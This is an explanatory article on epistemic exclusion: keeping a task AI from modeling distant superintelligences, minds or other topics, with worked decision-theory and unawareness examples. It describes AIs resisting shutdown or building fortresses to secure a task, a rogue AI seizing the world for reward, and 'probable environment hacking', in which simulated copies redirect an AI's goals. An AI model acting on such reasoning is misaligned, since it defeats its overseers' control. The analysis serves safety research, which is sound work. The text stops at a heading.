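# Keeping a task AI from reasoning about distant superintelligences and other excluded topics

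## The task AI and the proposal to limit what it thinks about

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what their builders intend. One proposal in the field is that an AI built for limited tasks should not think about certain subjects. The main example is a hypothetical superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, that is too far away to have any physical contact with the AI, or is in another universe. Such a mind might deceive or extort an AI that worked out in detail what the mind would do. Proponents have suggested similar limits on thinking about human minds and the AI's own mind.

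Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, set out most of the proposal in 2015 and 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He calls such a limit an "epistemic exclusion", meaning that the AI does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way. This is an odd thing to want, because knowing more usually makes an engineer better at the job. The case for it depends on what the AI is for and how it turns beliefs into actions.

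### Task AI and sovereign AI

A task AI carries out a series of orders that people give it. Under the definition in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, each order also has a limited scope, so a bounded amount of effort and resources completes it, and more effort does not keep making the result count as better. A sovereign AI acts on its own judgement of what is good, without waiting for orders, and may pursue aims that lie far in the future. Both ideas go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a task AI a "genie". Pablo's encyclopedia entry *Sovereign AI* cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the idea of a sovereign AI.

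Yudkowsky's standard example of a task is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. He explained the choice in a podcast transcribed as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). The task is clearly physically possible, but nobody knows how to do it, so the AI would have to invent new biotechnology. It also raises no deep moral question. Yet Yudkowsky thinks that getting an AI to do it "without destroying the whole damned universe" contains 90% of the alignment problem, if not 99%.

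He thinks the danger lies in how a powerful AI would go about it. If the AI's only goal is to maximize the probability that the strawberries end up on the plate, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not finish the task once it was off. It also has a reason to build further superintelligences to help and to put giant fortresses around the plate, because each of these pushes the probability a little closer to 1. A good task AI would grow the strawberries, put them on the plate and stop, without taking any of these extra steps.

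A safe task AI may be easier to build than a safe sovereign, for several reasons. It can ask its users questions before and during the work. Its builders can limit its abilities to what the task needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing one task well enough is hard, but it may be simpler than describing everything that people value. Arbital describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and warns that whoever gives orders to an obedient machine will be tempted to misuse it.

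Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed this advantage in a long exchange on the same page. Yudkowsky (2015) thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its users well, and he expected that consulting humans on every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. If he is right about prediction, an AI kept from modeling human minds in detail may be unable to follow instructions.

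Yudkowsky later became pessimistic about both kinds of AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay, he argued that a first attempt could not produce a sovereign that wants exactly what humanity would want. He thought an AI that accepts correction and shutdown was less hopeless, but still "lethally unworkable" with the methods of the time.

A task helps settle what an AI may think about because it implies a rough list of relevant subjects. The strawberry task requires cell biology, chemistry, optics and a good deal of engineering, but it does not obviously require a theory of alien civilizations. A sovereign has no such list, because anything might bear on what is good.

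### Models, priors and expected utility

An AI models something when it contains a structure it can use to predict how that thing behaves. A model of a strawberry cell might predict how the cell responds to a growth hormone. A crude model of a user might predict only that requests arrive on weekday mornings, while a detailed one might predict which argument would change the user's mind. Minds are unusual in that a very good way to predict what a clever one will conclude is to go through the same reasoning. A sufficiently detailed model of a mind is therefore, to some degree, a working copy of it.

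A prior is the set of probabilities that an AI gives to the possible explanations before it sees a piece of evidence. Suppose the strawberry AI has grown its second berry and gives a 10% prior probability to some of the cells being damaged. It then runs a scanner that flags 90% of damaged berries but also 20% of sound ones, and the scanner flags this berry. Out of 100 such berries, 10 would be damaged, and the scanner would flag 9 of them. It would also flag 18 of the 90 sound berries. Since 9 of the 27 flagged berries would be damaged, the AI's probability of damage rises from 10% to one third.

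To choose by expected utility, the AI gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is. For each available action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an identical pair on the plate is worth 1 and a mismatched pair is worth 0. Growing a fresh berry is certain to succeed but takes time, so suppose it is worth 0.8. Before the scan, serving the berry had an expected utility of 0.9, so the AI would have served it. After the flag, the expected utility of serving it is about 0.67, so the AI grows a fresh berry instead.

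The AI's goals stayed the same throughout. It acted differently because one of its beliefs changed, so anyone who could control the scanner could control the AI without changing its goals. So could anyone who could influence how the AI explains its evidence, and much of the worry about distant minds is that they could have this influence.

Real systems need not work through explicit tables of probabilities and utilities, and language models don't. The original texts mostly use this idealized calculation because it makes it possible to say what a very capable agent would do without knowing how anyone will build it.

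### What a choice affects

Expected utility doesn't specify what an agent should treat as depending on its action when it works out the consequences. In causal decision theory, the conventional answer, the agent counts only what the action causes. In logical decision theory, a family of newer theories, the agent also counts the effects of its choice on everything that mirrors or predicts its reasoning.

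The difference is easiest to see with two identical programs in separate rooms. Each must press a button marked C or D, and neither can send the other a message. The payoffs here are those in Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else*, which is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other presses C | Other presses D |
|---|---|---|
| **You press C** | $2 each | you $0, other $3 |
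| **You press D** | you $3, other $0 | $1 each |

A causal reasoner notes that its choice of button doesn't affect the other room, so it assigns a fixed probability p to the other program pressing C. Pressing D then earns 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p dollars on average, and pressing C earns 2p, so D is better by one dollar whatever p is. Both programs reason this way, so they both press D and get $1 each.

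A logical reasoner objects to holding p fixed, because the two programs are identical and have the same input, so they will give the same output. Each gets $2 if both press C and $1 if both press D, so the reasoner presses C. Arbital compares the pair to two pocket calculators, one on Earth and one on Mars, which both answer 4 when someone asks for 2 + 2. No signal passes between them, and it would be a mistake to think that the one on Mars could answer 5 while the other still answered 4. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which describes a forerunner of the logical theories, Yudkowsky had earlier written that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation, wherever that computation runs.

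An agent's decision can settle what another agent predicts even if the other agent is an accurate predictor rather than an exact copy. In a well-known puzzle, a driver finds a selfish traveller dying of thirst in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1000, payable in the city. The driver is not a copy of the traveller but reads faces well enough to predict whether the traveller will pay. A causal reasoner would have nothing to gain by paying once in the city, so it would keep the money. The driver sees this and leaves without it. A logical reasoner treats "pay once I am in the city" as one decision that settles both what it does later and what the driver predicts now, so it decides to pay, gets the lift and survives.

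Many people who work on these questions think that the causal theory gets such cases wrong. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that neither of the two standard decision theories can describe an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate. But the feature that lets a logical reasoner cooperate with its twin and get out of the desert also makes it responsive to minds it has only reasoned about, which is less welcome.

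### A mind that sends no signal

In this literature, a distant superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than humans that has no physical contact with the AI in question. It may be in another universe, or in a galaxy so far away that light has not had time to travel between them. It is natural to assume that such a mind can't harm us because it can't reach us.

The trouble would start inside the AI, perhaps with an innocent question such as why a universe this large shows no sign of other civilizations (the Fermi paradox). To answer it well, the AI models how civilizations develop, and some of the civilizations in its model build superintelligences. The AI then works out what those superintelligences would do, including what they would do about AIs like itself, and acts on its conclusions. Nothing arrives from outside at any step. Yudkowsky writes in *Distant superintelligences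 can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* that the immediate harm comes from the local AI's model of the distant mind, not from the distant mind itself. The distant mind therefore doesn't need to exist, as long as the AI finds it probable enough to take into account.

A chess player does something similar when she leaves a pawn alone because she has foreseen the reply, though her opponent has said nothing. The distant case differs in that the opponent, if there is one, could work out that AIs like this one probably exist and what they would conclude about it. If it uses a logical decision theory, it may count those conclusions among the things its own choices affect. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* names several ways this could go wrong, including blackmail and false beliefs about where the AI is. According to the article, an AI is safe from this to the extent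 that it cannot model a dangerous mind or cannot use a logical decision theory.

The remedy proposed on the same page is that designers should aim for a first AI that "just does not think about aliens, period", since no known task requires a non-sovereign AI to think about distant superintelligences. The argument rests as much on how little the exclusion would sacrifice as on the danger. Even someone who thinks the scenario far-fetched might accept the exclusion if the task AI loses nothing by it.

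### Where the proposal came from

The concern about distant superintelligences came before the proposal to stop an AI from thinking about them. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with noticing, in a security context, that a distant mind could manipulate an AI's picture of its surroundings, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion. Yudkowsky described the general idea of a forbidden subject on a separate page, *Epistemic exclusion*, which he last edited on 28 December 2015. The page on distant superintelligences and the AI's probable environment reached its present form on 9 March 2016. Six days later, Yudkowsky (2016) reported in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task AI. Another page on Arbital described a "behaviorist genie", an AI that may model minds only with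 an approved class of models, partly to avoid distant superintelligences. Christiano commented there that the concept might become relevant one day, but was not worth thinking about until more urgent questions had run out.

The proposal came back in 2022 in an unusual form. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, announced that he was writing a list of design principles as part of a novel. In the story, a civilization more careful than ours works out how it would build a "Bounded Thing", a machine that does a single task or class of tasks and does not destroy the world in the process. He challenged readers to write a better list before he published his. Three of his principles matter here:

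- "Behaviorism" tells the builders not to let the machine model other minds in enough detail to predict them accurately.
- "Domaining" tells them to let it find out only what its task requires, and to keep separate fields of knowledge apart where possible. It should not be reasoning about its operators while it designs a molecular tool.
- "Whitelisting" tells them to draw every boundary by listing what is allowed, not what is forbidden.

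The Arbital page on aliens proposed excluding only one subject, but the later fictional list of principles would exclude accurate models of any mind and, ideally, anything the task does not need. According to the text under "Behaviorism", several of the other principles ought on their own to defeat an attack by hostile aliens, but it is a better defence not to model other minds at all. Christiano was again unconvinced. In his reply to Yudkowsky's challenge, he wrote that a list of principles seemed to be at the wrong level of abstraction, and that he would rather ask what makes a system accept correction.

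Neither the Arbital pages nor the novel contains a working method. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable epistemic exclusion, meaning one that an AI able to change itself would choose to keep. He did not think such things were impossible. In MIRI's transcript of the 2018 conversation, he said that someone who understood minds far better than anyone then did could build one that believed 51 was prime (it is 3 times 17) and had no other defect.

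The proposal's usefulness depends on three questions. The first is whether the AI's builders can specify what to exclude, given that almost every fact is connected to many others. The second is whether they can enforce the exclusion, and whether a capable AI would keep to it. The third is how much worse an AI would be at growing strawberries if it were not allowed to think about other minds.

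## What it means to exclude a topic

Yudkowsky defined an epistemic exclusion as a hypothetical limit that keeps an AI from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or lets the AI model it only with a restricted class of models that cannot reach maximum predictive accuracy. If the exclusion is reflectively stable, the AI also doesn't want to model that part.

An excluded topic can therefore be a place, a kind of being or a fact of arithmetic. The restricted class of models is useful for topics an AI can't avoid altogether, such as its users, whom it might represent only as a source of requests.

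What it means to exclude a topic depends on what counts as a model of it. On a narrow reading, only the parts of the AI labelled as being about the topic count, so the builders could satisfy the definition by deleting them. On a broader reading, anything inside the AI that makes predictions about the topic counts, even if nobody meant to put it there. The broader reading is the one that matters for safety, since an alien mind would be just as dangerous if the AI modeled it under another name.

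### Five conditions that can pass for an exclusion

Consider an AI that manages a household's budget. Its builders don't want it to model what is in the basement, which happens to be a freezer, and they notice that it never mentions one. Any of five things could be going on:

| Condition | The budget AI | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the data | Thinks there may be a freezer, has no evidence either way | No, it has a model and is waiting for evidence |
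| Lacks the concept | Has no idea that there are such things as freezers | Yes, until it forms the concept |
| Has the concept but doesn't pursue it | Could work out what is in the basement, never starts | Yes, if nothing else inside it does the same work |
| Knows but gives it no weight | Knows about the freezer, plans the budget as if it didn't | No |
| Knows but doesn't say | Knows, plans accordingly, keeps quiet | No |

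An agent that only lacks information about a topic can still wonder about it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of work in economics and computer science, contrasts this with a lack of conception, where the agent may never have thought of the topic at all. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. They mean that the possibility of such a disease had not occurred to her. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, which is different from being unaware. Withholding data would do little to keep an AI from thinking about a distant superintelligence, since the AI has no data about one to begin with and arrives at the idea by reasoning.

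An agent can also have a concept without attending to it. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish attending to something from being able to conceive of it and being able to process it. Their example of inattention is a Scotland Yard inspector in a Sherlock Holmes story, who doesn't think about the fact that a dog did nothing in the night. He understands Holmes as soon as Holmes mentions it, so he already had the concepts. Inattention is the condition closest to that of an AI that doesn't want to model something, but it doesn't remove knowledge. As Fritz and Lederman point out, people know that there are more than four stars in the universe without attending to how many there are.

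An AI that knows about a topic but gives it no weight doesn't meet the definition, though it might serve some of the same purposes. An extortionist gains nothing if the threat never affects the AI's decisions. But giving the topic no weight would not prevent mindcrime, which is harm to a conscious being that exists only as a simulation inside an AI, because running the simulation does the harm. An AI that knows about the topic and only keeps quiet about it prevents neither extortion nor mindcrime, and its builders may wrongly think they have succeeded.

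### The mathematician and 333

Yudkowsky tried the definition on two puzzles. One is how to build a really good mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. (It isn't, because 333 = 9 × 37.)

The digits give the answer away. Since 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1, the number can be rewritten:

333 = (3 × 99) + (3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3)

The first two terms are multiples of 9, so 333 is a multiple of 9 if the sum of its digits is, and that sum is 9. This shortcut is called casting out nines, and the mathematician would have to ignore it whenever it saw 333 written in decimal. But the shortcut follows from how decimal notation works and from the rule for multiplying out brackets, so nobody could delete it as a separate fact, and a mathematician without those couldn't do long multiplication. An exception for 333 alone wouldn't be enough either, because the mathematician could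 factor 666 or 999 and then divide.

Multiplication shows even faster that 333 is not prime. If someone asks for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), the mathematician gets 300 + 30 + 3 = 333, and has now written 333 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, which is impossible for a prime. It could get the calculation wrong on purpose, or forget the question before reading the answer. It could also refuse to do the calculation, but it would have to know that the answer is 333 to know that it should refuse.

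The ban keeps spreading in this way. The mathematician can't arrange 333 seedlings in nine equal rows, or list the primes between 330 and 340 (331 and 337) and notice that 333 isn't among them. Each new exception makes the mathematician worse at arithmetic that nobody wanted to restrict. Yudkowsky's 2018 remark about a mind that believes 51 is prime suggests he thought a skilled enough builder could contain the damage, but nobody has shown how.

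### The freezer in the basement

In the other puzzle, an AI has to be very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of someone's basement. Yudkowsky expected many naive solutions to fail because the AI would build a proxy model, something that isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role. The AI would do this because the proxy would help it predict everything else.

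For example, suppose the freezer is either on or off for the whole period, with probability 0.5 each. The monthly electricity bill is high with probability 0.9 if the freezer is on and 0.2 if it is off. Before any bills arrive, the chance of a high bill is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Then a high bill comes. Someone who knows about the freezer would conclude that it is on with probability 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. The next bill is therefore high with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77.

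Suppose an AI has never heard of freezers but has seen the bills of many similar households. In those households, the next bill is high 77% of the time after a high bill and 28% of the time after a low one. So after a high bill, the AI also predicts 0.77. Anyone who knows the two billing rates can recover a belief about the freezer from that prediction, because the probability of a high bill is always 0.2 plus 0.7 times the probability that the freezer is on. Subtracting 0.2 from 0.773 (the same prediction to three places) and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.82 again.

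The proxy gets better as bills accumulate. The best forecaster keeps a running score, which it multiplies by 4.5 after each high bill and divides by 8 after each low one. After three high bills in a row, it predicts another with probability 0.89. A programmer who inspected this AI would find a variable that summarizes past bills and no variable for a freezer, even though the running score equals the odds that the freezer is on.

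The builders could forbid the AI to use any pattern between bills. It would then predict 0.55 every month. A standard way to score a forecaster is to add log₂(1/p) bits when something happens to which it gave probability p, so lower scores are better. An AI that uses the last bill averages about 0.81 bits a month and one that ignores it averages about 0.99, so the ban worsens the score by about 0.18 bits a month. Compared with an AI that has a long record of bills, which averages about 0.60, the loss is closer to 0.40. All of this loss is in predicting bills, which the builders never meant to restrict. They can't avoid it in this example, since the bills are related to each other only through the freezer.

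Neural networks do learn hidden causes from the patterns those causes leave behind. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained only to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a process with hidden states. They worked out what an ideal observer would believe about those states and found these beliefs laid out in the networks' internal activity, even where the theory predicted an intricate fractal shape. The beliefs also contained information about the whole future of the sequence, beyond the next symbol. This need not always happen, since *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some sequences, a next-symbol predictor can exist whose final internal summary is not a full belief of this kind.

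*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves more generally that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An observer can extract this model from the agent's choices alone, much as someone could find the budget AI's 0.77 by offering it bets at different odds. If the agent can handle goals that need n steps of reasoning, the error in the extracted model is at most on the order of 1/√n.

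The original proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, which brings the result closer to the case of a freezer that nobody sees. Agents that randomize still have to learn a model, but the model an observer can extract from them is less accurate. Neither result gives a reason to expect an agent to model something that makes no difference to its goals, so a basement that affected nothing upstairs would be easy to exclude.

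### Unawareness in logic and economics

Logicians and economists have studied for decades how to describe an agent that doesn't have some possibility in mind. Their usual account of knowledge makes this difficult because of the problem of logical omniscience. In that account, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Theorems are true in every possible world, so every agent knows every theorem, including the one about 333.

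*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985, a preliminary version of a 1988 paper) proposed that an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo) restates the idea as a formula, in which explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness. Implicit knowledge is the usual kind, and awareness is a list of sentences attached to each world. A sentence might be on the list because the agent has all the concepts in it, or could compute within a certain time whether it is true. The time limit doesn't help with 333, since anything able to do arithmetic can divide by 3.

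The list can have gaps anywhere. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, show that even in the strictest version of this logic, the only law specific to knowledge is that whatever an agent knows is true. The logic can therefore consistently describe a mathematician who explicitly knows that 3 × 111 = 333 but doesn't explicitly know that 333 has a factor. This doesn't help anyone build such a mathematician, because the description just leaves the sentence off the list. Schipper finds implicit knowledge without awareness hard to interpret, and compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but isn't aware of it.

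Economists tried something simpler. They start with a set of states, each a full description of how the world might be, and treat an event such as "the freezer is on" as the set of states in which it is true. Dekel and colleagues asked whether an agent in such a model could be unaware of an event, and put three conditions on unawareness:

- An agent that is unaware of an event doesn't know that it happened, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
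- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then added the usual assumption that an agent knows everything that is true in every state. Under these conditions, the agent can't be unaware of anything.

The proof starts by supposing that the budget AI is unaware of the freezer. By the third condition, it is also unaware of being unaware of the freezer. The first condition then implies that it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of the freezer. But by the second condition, "the AI does not know that it is unaware of the freezer" is true in every state. This contradicts the usual assumption that the AI knows whatever is true in every state. Weakening that assumption so that the AI need only know obvious truths about things it is aware of, such as "if the bill is high, the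 bill is high", doesn't help much, because an agent that is unaware of anything is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues argue that the problem arises because each state serves as both the analyst's and the agent's description of a way the world might be. If an agent is unaware of freezers, its descriptions should leave out whether a freezer is on or off.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) gives the two jobs to different sets of states. It uses a collection of state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others, and a map from each richer space to the poorer ones. In the richest space for the budget AI, a state might be "bill high, freezer on". The AI considers only states in a poorer space, such as "bill high". In that space, "the freezer is on" and "the freezer is off" are each neither true nor false, so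 the AI is unaware of the question as well as the answer. The model satisfies all three conditions and still lets the AI know plenty about bills. It also lets one agent know what another is unaware of, as an AI's builders would need to.

Some researchers dispute that the simpler models needed repair. Fritz and Lederman argue that the three conditions need to hold only in states that represent real situations, not in those that exist just to describe what the agent believes, and they give a three-state example in which unawareness is still possible. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) rejects the assumption that the agent knows everything true in all states and replaces it with a revised version. Either way, the theorem is about how to describe agents, and it can't show that an exclusion is impossible, since people are unaware of things all the time.

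The theorem suggests that builders could make the mistake of trying to exclude a topic by changing an AI's probabilities. That wouldn't make the AI unaware of anything if it reasons with one fixed table of possible worlds, much like the simple economic model. The builders would have to give it a coarser table.

Even a coarser table doesn't prevent proxies. Suppose the AI's states mention only this month's bill and next month's. It can still learn that two high bills in a row have probability 0.425, whereas the probability would be 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, if the bills were unrelated. The AI would be unaware of the freezer in the sense of Heifetz and colleagues, but it would still have a proxy model of it, because a proxy needs only a pattern among things the AI can already describe.

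Unawareness can also limit what an agent knows about other subjects. *Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis, 2011) illustrates this with a version of the Holmes story in which Dr Watson takes the inspector's place. Watson wonders whether there was an intruder, but he never thinks of the dog's silence, so he doesn't think of the rule that no barking means no intruder. He can't answer his own question, and he wrongly concludes that Holmes can't either. An AI without the freezer pattern would make the same mistake about the householder, who can predict the next bill better than the AI thinks anyone could.

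### Lacking a topic and obeying a rule about it

Builders could try to keep an AI from having any concept of distant superintelligences, or they could give it the rule "do not model distant superintelligences". The two approaches might produce similar behavior, but they would work very differently.

An AI that follows the rule has to recognize which thoughts the rule covers, so it needs some concept of a distant superintelligence. That means it isn't unaware of the topic in the economists' sense. Dekel and colleagues thought an agent could reasonably know that it is unaware of something, but not which thing, and an AI whose rule names the topic does know which thing. The rule could still work, because having a concept of a mind takes much less than predicting what that mind would do. But the AI would have to stop early, before checking whether a line of thought is forbidden turned into following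 it.

An AI that lacks the concept has nothing to check and no reason to avoid the topic. Galanis notes that once Holmes mentions the dog, Watson can use information that was available to him all along. A user's stray remark about aliens could similarly prompt a task AI to use what it already knows. The AI's own reasoning could do this too, since it presumably knows about intelligence and about other galaxies and could put them together. Yudkowsky's definition requires that the AI not *want* to model the topic, but it is hard to see how an AI could prefer not to think about something it can't represent.

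A separate program, rather than the AI, could hold the concept of the excluded topic and watch the AI's thoughts for it. The builders could also use a whitelist, which never has to name the excluded topic. Alternatively, the AI might know that its builders have left something out without knowing what. Fritz and Lederman describe a model in which an agent knows that it is unaware of something, but there is no particular thing that it knows it is unaware of. Such an AI could accept the omission, but a curious one might start guessing what was left out.

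### How much exclusion is enough

The mathematician and basement cases are hard because they require the AI to be completely ignorant of one thing and as accurate as possible about everything else. Yudkowsky concedes at the end of his page that a practical exclusion may not have to be perfect, since it would only need to be good enough for its purpose.

The freezer example has a middle setting of this kind, in which the builders let the AI use last month's bill but no earlier ones. The AI then gets about 0.18 of the 0.40 bits a month that a long record would eventually provide. However many years of bills arrive, anyone who infers its belief about the freezer from its predictions will always get either 0.82 or 0.11, whereas an AI with the full record would become almost certain. If the builders only wanted to prevent near-certainty, they could use this setting and keep almost half the benefit.

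The corresponding question for a distant superintelligence is how detailed an AI's model of it has to be before the model becomes dangerous. An AI that merely thinks such minds are possible has a very crude model of them, which may be harmless if the AI can't use it to work out how one of those minds would respond to the AI.

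## How simulated copies could mislead an AI about where it is

Even without a very detailed model of a distant superintelligence, a task AI might get into trouble just by concluding that the superintelligence probably runs simulations of AIs like the task AI. If each copy has the same memories and receives the same inputs, the AI can't tell whether it is the original. If there are enough copies, it may decide that it is probably one of them. Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment hacking", because the distant superintelligence changes what the AI takes to be its most probable environment.

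### Who is at the keyboard

Suppose the builders of the strawberry AI tell it to do what "the programmers who cause these keystrokes" really want. This is a reasonable instruction. People mistype, and they ask for things they don't mean, so it seems better to serve the people behind the keystrokes than to obey the keystrokes literally. Programmers call this "do what I mean", or DWIM. But the AI now has to work out what causes the keystrokes, and it could go wrong as follows:

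1. The AI considers what else the universe contains and concludes that some civilizations have probably built superintelligences.
2. It reasons that one of these minds would like to influence AIs on other worlds, because such an AI may end up controlling a large region of space.
3. It works out that the mind could do this by running many copies of those AIs, each of which seems to receive keystrokes from programmers.
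4. Since it can't distinguish itself from the copies, it concludes that it is probably in a simulation.
5. The cause of its keystrokes is then probably the superintelligence, so the AI does what the superintelligence wants.

The AI is still following its instruction, but the instruction now refers to someone else. An AI that cared about the keystrokes themselves would be harder to mislead this way, because the people in the laboratory actually decide which keys to press.

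Yudkowsky expects the hack to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI uses "naturalized induction" or something similar, which means that it treats itself as part of the world and asks what causes its inputs.
- The AI thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in our future light cone, the region of space and time that events here can still affect.
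- Beliefs about the environment can redirect the AI's preferences, as in the keystroke example.

The second condition gives the distant mind a reason to run the copies. Running copies of a fairly primitive AI would use very few of its resources, and in return it might gain everything the original AI goes on to control. It would do even better if the original AI expected the copies and the distant mind never had to run them.

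An epistemic exclusion removes this condition, because an AI with no views about distant superintelligences has no views about what they simulate. Yudkowsky also hopes for alarms that would go off when an AI starts to imagine distant minds thinking about how to hack it.

### A plan to bluff a rogue AI

The idea first appeared as a way to protect people from an AI. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that humans could make a dangerous AI behave by giving it reason to suspect it was in a simulation. He worked through an example on his blog, where he also published *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007).

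In the example, Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide who builds the world's first powerful AI. Alice would build a friendly one. Bob would try to do the same but would mistakenly build one that seizes the world to secure its own reward. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will simulate the AI Bob would have built, feed it the inputs it would have had, and cut off its reward unless it treats people well.

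If Bob wins, his AI knows about Alice's promise but can't tell whether it is in the real world or the simulation. Nelson gives it a reward of 1 for seizing the real world, 0 for trying to do so in the simulation, and 0.999 for sparing people in either case. If p is the probability that it is in the simulation, seizing the world is worth 1 − p on average, so the AI does better by sparing people whenever p is above 0.001. Alice can easily raise p above that threshold by making a promise that Bob's AI finds credible.

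Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would accept such reasoning in their own lives, but he thought an AI might. He also listed ways the plan could fail. For example, the AI's creators, confident that their own world was real, might give it an axiom that its world is not a simulation. The designer of a task AI would want something close to this axiom.

Nelson later found a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga that described a similar case, with the villain Dr. Evil in place of the AI. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should let the threat deter him, but wasn't "entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. *Message to Any Future AI* calls the plan "Rolf Nelson's attack" and turns it into a message for AIs to find, which tells them that someone is probably testing their benevolence in a simulation.

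For a while, Yudkowsky called the alien version "Christiano's hack". Christiano asked him not to, because he thought the problem had been clear to many people before he wrote about it and that he would probably suffer from having his name on it.

### How to count the copies

How strongly the AI believes it is a simulated copy depends on how it counts the copies. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone runs a million copies of it and a 99% chance that nobody runs any. There is one original in either case.

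Under the self-sampling assumption, the AI reasons as though it were a random pick from all the observers like it that actually exist. If someone runs the copies, it is almost certainly one of them. If nobody does, it is the original. Its credence that it is a copy is therefore

0.01 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,001 ≈ 1%.

Under the self-indication assumption, the AI reasons as though it were a random pick from all the observers like it that *might* exist, so a possible world counts for more if it contains more of them. The expected number of copies is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and the number of originals is 1. Its credence that it is a copy is

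10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 99.99%.

A distant superintelligence would have much more leverage over the AI under the self-indication assumption than under the self-sampling assumption. Under the first, the AI would assign a 50% chance to being a copy even if the chance that the million copies exist were only one in a million, and the superintelligence could always raise that probability by running more. Under the second, copies beyond the first hundred or so barely change the probability, so the superintelligence would have to convince the AI that the copies probably exist.

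Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right. The self-indication assumption favors theories in which the universe contains many observers, even without astronomical evidence. The self-sampling assumption gives different answers depending on which observers count as "like" the AI. An AI's builders could choose between the two assumptions without realizing it.

### Whether experience would correct the AI

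Christiano replied to Yudkowsky by distinguishing two regimes. In the weak regime, the AI makes only a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and the total damage is limited if people notice and correct them. He still thought this placed a very hard constraint on the design, since a few errors must not be able to do serious harm. Every prediction system in the AI could make the same mistake at once and keep making it until a human stepped in. But he thought many less exotic problems impose the same constraint.

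In the strong regime, the AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and it might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano agreed that this would be dire but considered it a failure of learning. An AI that has wrongly expected the simulators to reveal themselves a hundred times should learn the general principle that it isn't in a simulation. In his view, an AI that gives equal weight to every observer it might be has already made a critical mistake.

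The copy-counting example shows how this learning could work. The AI starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that it is a copy. Suppose that at each important decision, the simulators visibly intervene in half of the simulations still running. A decision without an intervention is then half as likely for a copy as for the original, so each one halves the odds. After 13 such decisions, the odds are about 1.2 to 1. After the fourteenth, they are about 0.6 to 1, and the AI thinks it is more likely to be the original.

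If the simulators rarely intervened, the AI would learn much more slowly whether it was in a simulation. If they intervened in only 1% of simulations at each decision, the AI would need 917 decisions without an intervention before its odds of being in a simulation fell below even. If they planned to intervene only once, at the decision they cared about, the AI would learn nothing from the earlier decisions.

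Yudkowsky answered that the AI's belief might be true. If an AI will submit only when it correctly predicts that someone is running millions of copies of it, he would expect distant superintelligences to do so. He accepted that bluffing would take fewer resources. But an AI with a good enough model of the superintelligence would detect the bluff, and simulating an early AI takes so few resources that the superintelligence would actually run the copies. If so, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one.

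Christiano was treating the belief as an error that feedback could correct, and he thought that calling it "true" or "false" assumed too much philosophy. On Yudkowsky's account, the builders instead need the AI not to act on the belief even if it is well founded, because the original AI is in their laboratory and they will suffer the consequences.

The simulators might also be able to stop the odds from falling, as Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. The simulators can stop a simulation soon after they intervene in it, and use the computer to start a new one from an untouched version of the present. In the example, 5,000 copies see an intervention at the first decision. If the simulators replace them with 5,000 new copies that remember an uneventful past, the odds return to 10,000 to 1, and they do so again after every later decision.

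### Simulators inside the universal prior

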